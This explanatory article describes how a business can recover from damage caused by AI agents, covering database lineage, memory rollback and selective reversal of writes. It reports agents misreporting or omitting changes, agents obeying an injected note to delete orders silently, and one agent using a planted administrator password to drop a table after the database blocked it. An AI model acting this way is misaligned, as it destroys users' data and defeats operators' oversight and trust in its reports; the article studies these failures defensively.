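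These percentages describe published complaints, so they don't show how often agents cause damage or misreport it. People are more likely to write about a lost home directory than a file they restored in a minute, which probably raises the share of permanent losses. Someone usually has to notice damage before reporting it, so the share who noticed immediately, 83%, is probably too high as well. Most of the 8% who remained unaware are included only because security researchers reported silent thefts of credentials. The counts for each product also depend on how many people use it and whether they have a public place to complain. Some users may blame an agent for damage that another program caused.

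### Checking agents' reports against known damage

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers know about every trial, including those nobody would have complained about. In the main part of the LibreDB study, Kaya and colleagues identified 739 trials in which an agent had caused damage, and checked whether the agent's final report mentioned a changed item.

In 123 of the 739, the agent left no report at all, nearly always because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. A scoring program found that another 49 reports missed or denied the change. When the researchers read those 49, they found that 23 were accurate. One, for example, had correctly named the dropped table and then added that another table was untouched. The corrected results are:

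| Measure | Trials or reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging trials with no usable account | 149 of 739 | 20.2% |
| Written reports that missed or denied the change | 26 of 616 | 4.2% |

Both figures are minimums. The program passed any report that named a changed item and didn't appear to claim that nothing had changed, and nobody reread the reports that passed. A report could name the right table, give the wrong number of deleted rows and still pass.

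The four models in these trials were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and had a tight turn limit. Stronger models with more turns would probably leave fewer runs without a report. But any agent can crash or run out of time before it reports, so a business needs records that don't depend on the agent finishing. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to find what needs restoring by comparing the database's state before and after, instead of relying on the agent's report.

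### Why the account can be wrong

The model receives a command's output, which may not show what the command changed. In the discount run, `reprice.sh` returned exit status 0 and no list of rows. An agent that was told to change 200 products and then saw a success status could reasonably report 200 changes. A more capable model could query the database before replying, but without that query it could not know the true number either.

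The model may also no longer have the relevant part of the conversation in its context. In 28 of the 290 public reports, the harness had removed the user's instructions when it shortened a long session. The same can happen to early tool results, and the model may then substitute a plausible guess. The harness's log of the full conversation is therefore better evidence than the agent's account of it.

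The model also writes its explanation after the event, from whatever is in its context. Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the database, so the agent could tell from the question what had happened and that it needed to give a reason. The reply about guessing may be correct, but the agent could have given the same reply if something else had led to the deletion. Notes the model wrote before the call are better evidence of its purpose, though they too may be incomplete.

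Attackers can also influence the agent's account. In one task in the LibreDB study, agents had to summarize customer-support notes, and one note contained an instruction for "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order first and not mention it. On the four databases that use SQL, agents that read the note deleted orders in 35% to 48% of trials. If an agent follows both parts of such an instruction, its summary will look complete and the deletion will appear only in the database's records.

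### What the account is good for

An account can save hours of searching. In *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory!*, a user describes losing the contents of a Mac while Claude was cleaning up an old project. The user gave Claude the log, and it pointed to this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The last item, `~/`, stands for the user's home directory. Anyone can check this explanation because it quotes a line from the log, but it doesn't show which files the command deleted before it stopped.

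An agent's account of an incident sometimes includes information that the logs lack. In an additional LibreDB trial, MariaDB blocked an agent from dropping a table, so the agent used the planted administrator password to drop it. The agent described this plainly in its report, whereas the database's records might have led an investigator to suspect a person.

The investigator should question the agent early, while the conversation is intact, but only after removing its ability to change anything. It helps to begin with neutral questions about facts, such as "List every command you ran after 14:00, with the files and services each one used," and ask about motives later. The answers show which logs to open first, and the agent's stated purpose may reveal that it misunderstood the original instruction.

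### When the records mislead

Records need interpretation too. In the LibreDB study, an agent working on ClickHouse renamed the live orders table to `orders_old` and never restored the name. Every row was intact, but the before-and-after comparison counted the table as lost. Someone who relied on that result might restore an old backup and erase newer orders, when renaming the table back would have been enough.

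In another trial, an agent had a read-only task on Valkey, an in-memory data store, and the comparison correctly showed that every object had disappeared. None of the agent's commands could have caused this. Kaya and colleagues think their test software probably restarted the busy server, which then loaded an empty data set.

An investigator can avoid both mistakes by looking for the exact step that produced each change. If a table is missing, for example, the investigator should search the log for a rename as well as a deletion. If no recorded call could have caused the change, the log may have a gap, or the cause may be a restart, a scheduled job or an employee's edit. The investigator should check these possibilities before attributing the change to the agent.

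## Finding data derived from the agent's writes

An investigator who knows which 1,000 prices were wrong still has to find where those prices went. Other programs may have copied them or used them in calculations before the shop restored the original rows. A cache, which keeps recent results to save time, can keep showing $17.96 for a product whose price is back to $19.95. A search index may still list that product under "below $18". The wrong price may also have influenced a revenue report, a model trained to forecast demand, or a note in another agent's memory, in a form nobody would recognize as a price.

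Conclusions drawn from false data can cause new mistakes even after the data is corrected. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated supply-chain assistant 24 facts, six of them false, and later corrected the false ones. On questions affected by an outdated conclusion, the assistant was right 90.7% of the time when the conclusion was still in its memory and 99.6% of the time without it.

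### Tables, columns and rows

Lineage is the record of which data came from which. *Relational Database Data Lineage Ontology* (2026) extends PROV's `wasDerivedFrom` relation to several levels of detail:

| Level | Example in the shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Table | `daily_revenue` derives from `products` | Whether the report used prices or only names |
| Column | `daily_revenue.total` derives from `products.price` | Which products' prices it used |
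| Row | The total for 5 December derives from row 5310, among others | Which fields of row 5310 it used |

The same vocabulary has a level for single values, such as the price in row 5310.

### Collecting lineage

*LINEAGEX* (2025) presents a Python library that works out column-level lineage by parsing a query, without running it. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) suggests putting such a parser in the database driver, the software that passes SQL to the database. The parser would then cover an agent's queries without the agent's cooperation.

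*DataTrace* (2026) tested one parser by changing one source column at a time, rerunning the real queries and checking which output columns changed. Across 13 projects, the parser found 904 of 958 links, with no false links. But the parser doesn't cover columns that only determine how rows are joined or grouped, and the test found 225 links of that kind.

The query `SELECT name FROM products WHERE price < 18` returns product 5310 only because its price is wrong, although the result contains no prices. OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* labels this dependence `INDIRECT` and uses `DIRECT` where the output value itself comes from the input. The shop has to follow both kinds of dependence to find data derived from the agent's writes.

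Parsing a query doesn't show when it ran. OpenLineage, an open standard for lineage records, covers this with events that programs send as they work. OpenLineage's *Object Model* has three main parts:

- A job is a process that reads or writes data, such as the program that produces the revenue report.
- A run is one execution of a job, with its own identifier.
- A dataset is a distinct collection of data, usually a table or a stored file.

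A run normally sends one event when it starts and another when it completes. This shortened, invented event is from the revenue report:

```json
{
  "eventType": "COMPLETE",
  "eventTime": "2026-12-06T00:10:45Z",
  "run": {"runId": "0193a1c4-..."},
  "job": {"namespace": "shop", "name": "nightly_revenue"},
  "inputs": [
    {"namespace": "postgresql://shop-db", "name": "shop.public.products"},
    {"namespace": "postgresql://shop-db", "name": "shop.public.orders"}
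  ],
  "outputs": [
    {"namespace": "postgresql://shop-db", "name": "shop.public.daily_revenue"}
  ]
}
```

Optional blocks called facets can add the SQL, the column links or the version of a dataset. OpenLineage's *Subset Definition Facets* can record the condition that a run used to select rows. If a report read only the rows for garden furniture, the shop can rule out any effect from the agent's change to a glass vase's row.

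A condition doesn't list individual rows, but *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (2025) describes systems that record them, such as Titian for the data-processing system Spark. Much of that research tries to reduce the overhead of capturing and storing this much detail. Ordinary business tables often contain row-level links already. For example, each line of an order identifies a product.

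### The forward search

The shop can search for derived data in these steps:

1. List the wrong rows and the period when each was wrong. Here that means the 1,000 wrongly discounted rows. The period runs from 14:02:07 on 5 December to 09:30 the next morning, when the shop restored the prices. If an employee corrected a price sooner, that row's period ends sooner.
2. Find the runs that read the table during that period. If the rows were wrong from time *a* to time *b*, keep every run that started before *b* and ended after *a*. A run that was already under way at 14:02:07 may have read either price, so it stays on the list until someone checks its output.
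3. Remove runs that could not have used the wrong values, with the help of column links, row conditions and row identifiers.
4. Treat each remaining output as a new wrong item and repeat the search from there. Its own period begins when the run wrote it and ends when someone corrects it. A shopping basket filled at 09:25 can carry a wrong price into an order at 09:40, after the shop has repaired the product table.
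5. Sort the results. Recompute whatever a program can rebuild from correct data, including caches, search indexes and trained models. Correct by hand anything that needs judgment. Where the data accurately record something that really happened, leave them alone and notify the people concerned.

For the orders, steps 2 and 3 take one query. The shop puts the 1,000 rows and their periods in a table named `wrong_prices` and runs:

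```sql
SELECT DISTINCT l.order_id
FROM order_lines AS l
JOIN wrong_prices AS w ON w.product_id = l.product_id
WHERE l.ordered_at >= w.wrong_from
  AND l.ordered_at < w.wrong_until;
```

In this invented case, the whole search finds 47 items beyond those that run 41 produced itself, which are already in the provenance graph:

| Item | How the price got there | Group | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|
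| Revenue report for 5 December | The nightly job read the product table at midnight | Recompute | Produces a new report and sends it to everyone who received the old one |
| Note in a purchasing agent's memory: "5310 earns too little at $17.96. Do not reorder." | The agent read row 5310 at 21:10 | Correct by hand | Removes the note and checks whether the agent cancelled any supplier orders |
| 45 orders | Customers bought wrongly discounted products | Notify | Keeps the prices customers paid and tells the accounts team |

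Rerunning a job on restored data can still give wrong results. Suppose the report multiplies the day's unit sales by the prices in the product table at midnight. The first version undervalued sales made before 14:02, when customers still paid full price. A rerun with the restored prices would overvalue the discounted sales made after that. The shop should change the job to use the price charged in each order.

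### What coarse lineage costs

With less detailed records, the same search would flag far more items:

| Level of record | Orders | Reports and files | Agents' notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 620 | 14 | 26 | 660 |
| Column | 620 | 5 | 9 | 634 |
| Row | 45 | 1 | 1 | 47 |

Every order placed in the period read the product table, so table-level records flag all 620. Column-level records rule out nine reports that used only names or stock levels, but no orders, because every order uses a price. Only row-level records show which orders contained an affected product. At two minutes per item, checking 660 items takes 22 hours, and checking 47 takes about an hour and a half. Without the time limit in step 2, table-level records would flag every order the shop has ever taken.

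Ordinary OpenLineage events, like coarse process records, can also create false links within a single job. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, gives the example of a job that copies data from table A to table C and from table B to table D. Readers of that job's events may infer four links instead of two. A newer format, described in OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet*, lists the sources of each output separately.

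Table-level lineage is still much better than none, because a false link costs only a few minutes of checking.

### Notes in an agent's memory

An agent's long-term memory is harder to search than a database because the model writes notes in its own words and may later merge them into summaries. Ding and colleagues found that systems can correct a stored fact but rarely recheck the summaries, skills and commitments derived from it. If several agents share a memory, a wrong note can spread faster than checks on each agent can contain it.

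Few systems can undo such damage. Only 27 of the survey's 435 works offered any kind of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it required. The 27 is a rough count of works with any of three abilities: restoring a stored fact, reversing a partly finished task, and, most rarely, undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The survey isn't exhaustive, but the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so the low count is unlikely to be the result of a poorly targeted search.

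Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, measured how much bad information stays available in six existing memory systems. After they deleted or corrected source items, or changed the tools that stored procedures relied on, the agent could still use 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items. Their own system first withdraws everything derived from the bad source, then rebuilds what it can and returns an item to use only after checking it. This brings the figure to zero, but only if the lineage is complete. When the researchers removed 1% of the lineage links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, because one missing link can hide everything derived further along.

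Withdrawing stored items doesn't change a model already trained on them. In one test, a small set of model weights had been trained on material that was no longer valid. Repairing only the stored items raised the share of that material the model suppressed from 8.7% to 12.5%. Also retraining the weights to forget the material raised the share to 86.4%.

Chae and colleagues question whether complete lineage is necessary. In one set of their tests, only 682 of 2,630 conclusions derived from a corrected fact were wrong. Suppose the purchasing agent stops reordering any product that earns too little or has a late supplier. If both were true of a product, correcting its price doesn't change the decision, because the supplier is still late. Chae and colleagues call the late supplier a certificate, meaning a set of facts that settles the conclusion whatever the other facts are. They prove that links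 to a certificate are enough for repair if the rules stay fixed, the agent applies them correctly, and it uses all the relevant facts when it recomputes.

To test this, they had a model record only the facts that supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, the links it recorded led to about half of the derived conclusions but nearly all of the wrong ones. The same number of random links led to only about two-thirds of the wrong ones. This helps explain why random losses did so much damage in Zhao and colleagues' test, although that test also counted items whose content was still correct.

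Selective links saved 44% to 57% of the recomputation in Chae and colleagues' tests. But having a separate model choose the links used about 102,000 tokens per test episode and saved at most about 2,500. The savings also nearly disappeared in a public test where each answer depended on a chain of lookups, because a correction made almost every derived note wrong. For a few short notes, the shop should recompute everything the search flags.

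*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that keeps any conclusion that also has a source unaffected by the error. In 150 simulated cases, it corrected the failed answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a method in which a model judged what to repair. But the failure came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the other method. The check for unaffected sources is lenient, since a travel plan with a destination and a budget passes if one good source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty note.

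### Restoring an earlier memory with ChronoMem

Another option is to return the whole memory to an earlier version. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system built on Google's open-source Agent Development Kit. Each time the agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem logs the change, saves a snapshot of the entire memory with a short description, and moves a pointer to the new version. The agent reads only the version at the pointer. To restore an earlier version, ChronoMem loads its snapshot, moves the pointer back and deletes all later versions.

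A user can choose a version by number or describe it, as in "undo the update about the Paris trip". ChronoMem then searches the descriptions by keyword and by meaning, and combines the two rankings with this formula:

score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + meaning rank)

A version ranked second in both searches scores 0.0323, slightly more than the 0.0318 for a version ranked first in one search and fifth in the other. Another model then reorders the highest-scoring candidates.

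Su and colleagues tested ChronoMem on two sets of long conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. Three small models answered questions as if they had never received the later information:

| Measure | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct version ranked first | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| Correct version in the top five | 38.9% | 60.2% |
| Answer score with ChronoMem | 31.3% to 38.5% | 44.6% to 55.1% |
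| Answer score with ordinary memory search | 19.4% to 28.9% | 31.0% to 35.5% |
| Answer score when only told to ignore later information | 0.9% to 2.8% | 0.0% to 1.2% |

The paper's text gives higher version-selection figures for MemoryAgentBench, 39.4% and 65.2%, than its results table, which is the source of the figures here.

Restoring a version works better than telling a model to disregard what it has read. Choosing the version from a description is much less reliable, since ChronoMem picked the wrong one in about four of five LoCoMo requests. The shop's forward search shows when the purchasing agent wrote the bad note, so the shop can select the version just before that by number instead of describing it.

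If only one note is bad, it is better to remove that note and anything derived from it than to restore the whole memory, which would also erase every useful note written since then. If the shop does restore an old version, it should first copy the current memory, because ChronoMem deletes the later versions. Su and colleagues don't try to undo outside effects, so any supplier orders the agent cancelled would stay cancelled.

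### What lineage cannot see

Lineage stops wherever data leave the recorded systems. An employee may have copied a price into a private spreadsheet, or a competitor's program may have collected prices from the shop's website. A manager who read the revenue report may have cut the advertising budget because sales looked weak. The budget change would have no recorded link to row 5310, and a corrected report wouldn't reverse it.

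The shop can use email lists and file-access logs to find people who probably received the report, but these don't show who read it or acted on it. In its correction, the shop should therefore give both the wrong and right figures, say how long the wrong one was in circulation, and ask whether anyone used it to make a decision.

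## Reversing selected changes from the record

The shop has to correct the prices before it rebuilds the reports and caches that came from them, or the new versions will repeat the errors. Its records contain the rows that changed, the old prices, the prices the agent left and every edit since. The shop still has to write the old prices back without erasing anyone's later work.

### The procedure

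1. Choose the changes to reverse, and leave out those that were correct.
2. Work out which changes relied on others, and plan to reverse the latest first.
3. Compare each item's current value with the after-image in the log. If they match, restore the before-image. If they differ, leave the item alone and send it to a person with all three values.
4. Rehearse the plan on a copy.
5. Run it on the live system, and log each reversal as a new change that points to the one it undoes.
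6. Read the data back to check the result.

### Choosing the rows

The shop begins with the 1,200 row events for run 41 and filters out those for the 200 discounts the sales manager wanted. It finds those products by the `clearance` tag in each before-image, because staff may have retagged some products since the run. If the filter doesn't leave exactly 1,000 events, someone has to compare the tags with the sales manager's list before going on.

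Some databases can do part of this work. Oracle's *DBMS_FLASHBACK* describes a procedure called `TRANSACTION_BACKOUT`, which reverses chosen transactions after they have committed. It looks for later transactions that depend on them, for example because they changed the same rows. The administrator chooses one of four options:

| Option | What Oracle does | Likely result for the price cut |
|---|---|---|
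| `NOCASCADE` (default) | Stops with an error if it finds a dependent transaction | Reverses nothing, because staff have edited some rows |
| `NOCASCADE_FORCE` | Ignores dependent transactions | Restores all 1,200 old prices, including over the staff edits |
| `NONCONFLICT_ONLY` | Reverses only the rows without a conflict | Restores up to 1,170 old prices, including the 200 that should stay discounted |
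| `CASCADE` | Reverses the dependent transactions too | Removes the staff edits, and perhaps orders that lowered the stock count in the same rows |

None of these options fits, because the script made the correct and incorrect cuts in one transaction. But two features of the procedure are worth copying. It locks the rows and tables involved so that no new dependency can appear, and it lets the administrator read a report before deciding whether to commit. The forced option is risky even when nobody has edited the rows. Oracle's *OCI-55511* explains that it can break the database's constraints, and that dependencies can go unnoticed if the required logging is off.

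### Putting the reversals in order

The agent edited the pricing file, ran the script, uploaded the price list and posted the message. A strict reversal would start with the message and end with the file. But restoring the previous price list would not help, because it lacks the 200 correct discounts. The shop therefore reverses what it can, latest first, and then rebuilds the rest from the corrected data:

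1. Block `reprice.sh`, so that it can't cut prices again during the repair.
2. Restore the wrong prices.
3. Restore the pricing file's earlier text. The 200 correct discounts are already in the database, and another run of the script would apply them twice.
4. Produce a new price list from the database and upload it.
5. Post a correction to the chat message.

The shop doesn't need to restore the temporary file that the script deleted, or move the previous price list back from the archive.

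### Restoring 970 prices

The shop puts the 1,000 wrong rows in a table named `repair_plan`, with the old price and the agent's price for each, and runs:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO agent_actions (run, call) VALUES (57, 'undo e5');
UPDATE products AS p
   SET price = r.old_price
  FROM repair_plan AS r
 WHERE p.id = r.product_id
   AND p.price = r.agent_price;
COMMIT;
```

The last condition compares the current price with the after-image. One statement does the check and the write, so nobody can change a price between them. The statement updates 970 rows and skips the 30 in which staff have changed the price.

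The condition ignores the rest of the row, because a vase's price is still wrong even if a customer has bought one and changed the stock count. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between relevant and irrelevant changes for agents that wait a long time before acting. Suppose an agent proposes an £80 refund when the limit is £100. The refund is still valid if someone then corrects the customer's name or lowers the limit to £90, but not if someone lowers the limit to £50 or issues the refund first. The paper's system, ATR, stores the conditions that justify an action and rechecks only those that a change affects. In 210,000 controlled runs, it always produced the outcome the developers had specified, which shows that ATR applies its conditions correctly, though someone still has to write the right conditions.

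Even if a price matches, an employee may have chosen it deliberately. The shop can find such rows by searching for later price events from other accounts, and should add them to the review. This example has no such rows.

### Reviewing the other 30

For each of the 30 rows, the reviewer sees the old price, the agent's price, the current price and the name of whoever set it. In this invented case, they fall into three groups:

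| What staff did | Rows | Example: old, agent's, current | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the old price back | 11 | $19.95, $17.96, $19.95 | Leave it |
| Adjusted the wrong price | 13 | $40.00, $36.00, $35.99 | Restore $40.00 after asking the employee |
| Set a new price for another reason | 6 | $25.00, $22.50, $29.00 | Keep $29.00, because the supplier's price has risen |

If the shop had restored all 1,000 old prices without checking, it would have overwritten 19 prices that staff had set. The old price would have happened to be right for 13 of those products. The other six would have gone back to prices that no longer covered the supplier's increase, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the errors. Reversing the whole run would also have removed the 200 correct discounts.

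### Rehearsing, logging and checking

The shop first runs the repair on a copy of the database with no connection to outside services, since a trigger might email customers about a price change. This test run should update 970 rows and skip 30. If an employee edits another wrong price before the live run, the live run will update 969 rows and skip 31, which is fine as long as the counts still add up to 1,000 and the extra skipped row goes to review.

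The repair is itself a change, so the row events record it under run 57, and the entry "undo e5" links it to the original mistake. *Baseline* also treats an undo as a new operation, which collaborators receive like any other edit. If the repair is wrong, the shop can reverse it the same way.

After the live run and the review, the shop reads the table and checks that:

- the 200 clearance products still have their discounts
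- the 970 restored products have their old prices
- the 30 reviewed products have the prices that the reviewer approved
- no other price has changed since the repair began, except through edits that the row events explain

It can also run the update again on the copy. The second run should change no rows, because none still holds the agent's price.

### What "Can You Undo It?" found

Waghmare and Sufi tested three recovery policies on files. They used four small text files that differed in character set and line endings, and put each through four situations, for 48 observations in all. The four files gave the same result every time:

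| Situation | Restore the saved file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Later edit to the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |
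| No saved copy available | Withholds the agent's edit | Withholds the agent's edit | Withholds the agent's edit |

The shop's SQL applies the middle policy to one field at a time, so it sends far less to review than a check on whole files would. A merge suits the pricing file, where an employee may have changed a different rule since the agent's edit. A person should still read the merged file, because two rules in separate paragraphs can depend on each other.

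A database test in the same study shows why the shop needs more than one final check. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that only compared the two states would have passed, even though the other person's row was gone. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend checking separately that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

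The Git undo that lost the markers of an unfinished merge had the opposite problem. It looked complete because it restored the branch, the files and the list of changes ready to commit, but anyone who then committed the files would record an ordinary change instead of a merge. The usual command doesn't restore the markers, though there may be another way to do it.

These were small tests of hand-picked cases on invented local data, so they can't show how often recovery works in practice. Waghmare and Sufi made each later edit before the recovery began, so they didn't test an edit that arrives between the check and the restoration. They also didn't test crashes, simultaneous writes, expired copies or lost permissions. The test program, not the paper's classifier, did the saving, merging and conflict checks.

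### When later work relied on the mistake

Comparing values protects later edits, but it doesn't correct decisions that relied on the wrong value, such as the 13 price adjustments. *Baseline* similarly notes that removing an operation from a history can be a problem because later operations may depend on what it did. Researchers have tried to solve this by rerunning the later work.

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server whose administrators can recover from their own mistakes in three steps. They rewind the whole system to a time before the mistake, repair the cause, and replay everything users have done since. A program in front of the server logs each request as a "verb", which records what the user wanted, such as deleting a certain message, rather than how the faulty server handled it. If a bad spam filter had rejected some mail, the replay would deliver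 it once the filter was repaired.

The replay can produce results that differ from what users have already seen. The system compares the new output with a record of the old, and if a message has changed or disappeared, it puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If the user had deleted a message after reading text that is now different, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again. It also delays the final notice of a failed delivery, typically by four hours, so that the administrator has time to fix the fault before the sender reacts.

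Brown and Patterson simulated the busiest period for 10,000 users. Logging added 484 milliseconds to the median mail-reading session, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of logs. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, while the storage system's own restore function, which can't be undone, took eight seconds. Replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as requests had arrived, so repeating a full day at that load would take more than 18 hours. The tests show that the design is feasible, but they didn't measure how well people recover with it because no real administrators took part.

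A shop using this method would replay every order since 14:00. An order for product 5310 would go through at $19.95, although the customer had agreed to $17.96, so the shop would need a rule for handling such differences.

In 2010, Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, presented Retro, which repeats much less. Retro records which programs read and wrote what on a Linux computer, and it takes regular snapshots of the files. To repair an intrusion, it works through these steps:

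1. It replaces the attacker's action with a harmless one, such as a write of zero bytes.
2. It rolls back the files that the action changed.
3. It goes through later actions in order and checks whether their inputs are now different.
4. It reruns those whose inputs have changed and skips the rest.

Suppose an attacker named Eve adds an account to the password file, and Alice then logs in. Alice's login reads the changed file, but her own entry is the same with or without Eve's, so Retro doesn't repeat the login. In a real attack that changed a password, checking whether a process's relevant input had changed meant Retro had to repair one process, instead of the 430 it would have had to repair otherwise.

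Retro repaired the damage from all ten attacks in the tests, six of them without human help. Two others needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to repeat work by hand. In the hardest case, the attacker had replaced the program that handles remote logins, so users would have had to redo every session. Recording slowed a website for submitting papers by 35% and produced 4 gigabytes of logs a day. Under extreme workloads, the slowdown was 89% to 127%, and the logs grew by 100 to 150 gigabytes a day. Retro also works on only one machine and assumes that the attacker hasn't taken over the kernel.

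### Why rerunning an agent is different

The record-keeping in these systems also works well for agents. To decide which later steps to recheck, a shop can use Retro's test of whether a step would have received different input. It can also follow Brown and Patterson's rule of explaining any change to something people have already seen.

Rerunning the work suits an AI agent less well. Even an ordinary program can behave differently the second time. After Retro removed Eve's account, rerunning the command that created Alice's account would have given her a different user number, and Retro would have had to repeat her whole session. Its developers changed it to try the original number first. A language model can vary far more, because it may choose another command, file or search pattern even when its input is the same. If the shop reran its pricing agent from the sales manager's instruction,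 the agent might make a new mistake or cut the 200 correct prices again. The shop should treat any rerun as a new job, with its own approval and log.

An agent restored to an earlier point may also not remember a payment it has already made. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to restrict what the agent retries. *REVISE* reruns less of an agent's workflow by keeping any finished step it can prove is still valid, even if it has to redo the steps around it.

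Asking a model to write the undo program is also a poor substitute for saved values. When Sah and colleagues tested writing saved values back after a later change, they also tested recovery programs written by a model. These worked in 243 of 300 cases when the later change was in a different part of the configuration, and in 131 when it was in the same part. The programs never succeeded where the saved values had failed. The comparison didn't test cases where the old values can't simply be written back, which are the cases Sah and colleagues designed their method for.

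### doover and Revoco

Two open-source tools put parts of the procedure into practice, and the descriptions here come from their makers.

doover adds an undo command for shell commands that Claude Code runs. It reads each command before it runs, works out which files are at risk and copies them. If a file has changed since the command, doover refuses to restore it and explains why. The user can preview the plan with `--dry-run` or override the refusal with `--force`. doover prepares the restored files beside the originals and then swaps them in, so a crash halfway leaves the originals intact. It logs each undo as a new action, which the user can reverse with `doover redo`.

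doover would offer only partial protection against `./reprice.sh`. It can't tell what a script will do, so it copies the working folder and notes that the copy may not cover everything. By default, it stops copying after five seconds. The shop could probably recover the old `pricelist.csv` this way, but not the database prices. When doover recognizes that a command affects remote systems, as `DROP TABLE` can, it marks the command as unrecoverable. It never blocks a command, even if doover itself has failed, so a user may find out too late that there is no copy.

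Revoco plans the reversal before the action runs, while the old state still exists. Its policy can require a person to approve any action with no known way to reverse it. It classes arbitrary shell commands as unknown, so a person would have had to approve `./reprice.sh`, though they could not have learned about the 1,200 rows from the command. If an agent's permissions are compromised, one call withdraws them, along with any that the agent passed on, and then reverses everything done under them, newest first.

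Revoco's documentation warns about a "phantom rollback", a plan that appears in the records but can't run. To detect this, Revoco can perform an action on a disposable item, reverse it and compare the item with its original state. It makes this comparison because a broken reversal can still report success. The shop's rehearsal serves the same purpose.

Revoco includes reversal plans for 91 operations in eight areas, such as cloud storage, payroll and databases. Only one area (files, Git and the shell) has been tested on real systems. The developer wrote the other plans from vendors' documentation and warns that a wrong plan is worse than none. In Revoco's own benchmark, which uses a simulated environment, it prevented or reversed 15 of 18 harmful scenarios.

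The shop could use both approaches, since Revoco determines whether an action should go ahead if it can't be undone, and doover checks whether an available undo is still safe to use.

### Where only compensation remains

The shop meets two of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration, because it has the old prices and the authority to write them back. It fails the third, even for the 970 restored prices, because outsiders could see the wrong prices on a public website overnight. The shop can correct the stored prices, but it also needs compensating actions for what people did in the meantime.

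Revoco requires whoever defines a compensating action to state what will remain afterwards. This is a good habit, because otherwise nobody takes responsibility for the remainder:

| What happened | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Customers placed 45 orders at wrong prices | Keep the prices they paid and tell the accounts team | The lost revenue |
| People read the chat message | Post a correction | Some may miss it or have already told others |
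| Outsiders downloaded the price list | Publish a new list with a clear date | Old copies that the shop can't reach |

Some business systems offer only compensation by design. According to Revoco's documentation, the accounting software SAP never deletes a posted entry but adds a second one that cancels it, and that second entry can't be reversed. To take back a completed payment, a company must cancel the payment, reopen the invoice it settled, and post the reversal, in that order. None of these steps recalls the notice the supplier has already received. Some reversals also have a deadline. In the personnel system Workday, for example, a company can withdraw certain changes only until payroll runs. The shop should therefore check for such deadlines before it starts reversing changes that can wait.

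A compensating action can also do harm. If an agent deleted an account because an attacker was using it, restoring the account would let the attacker back in. The repair program should send each refund with an idempotency key, and a person should approve refunds and account restorations.

The correction to the chat message could read: "Only our 200 clearance products are discounted. If you have already ordered anything else at the lower price, you will still pay that price."
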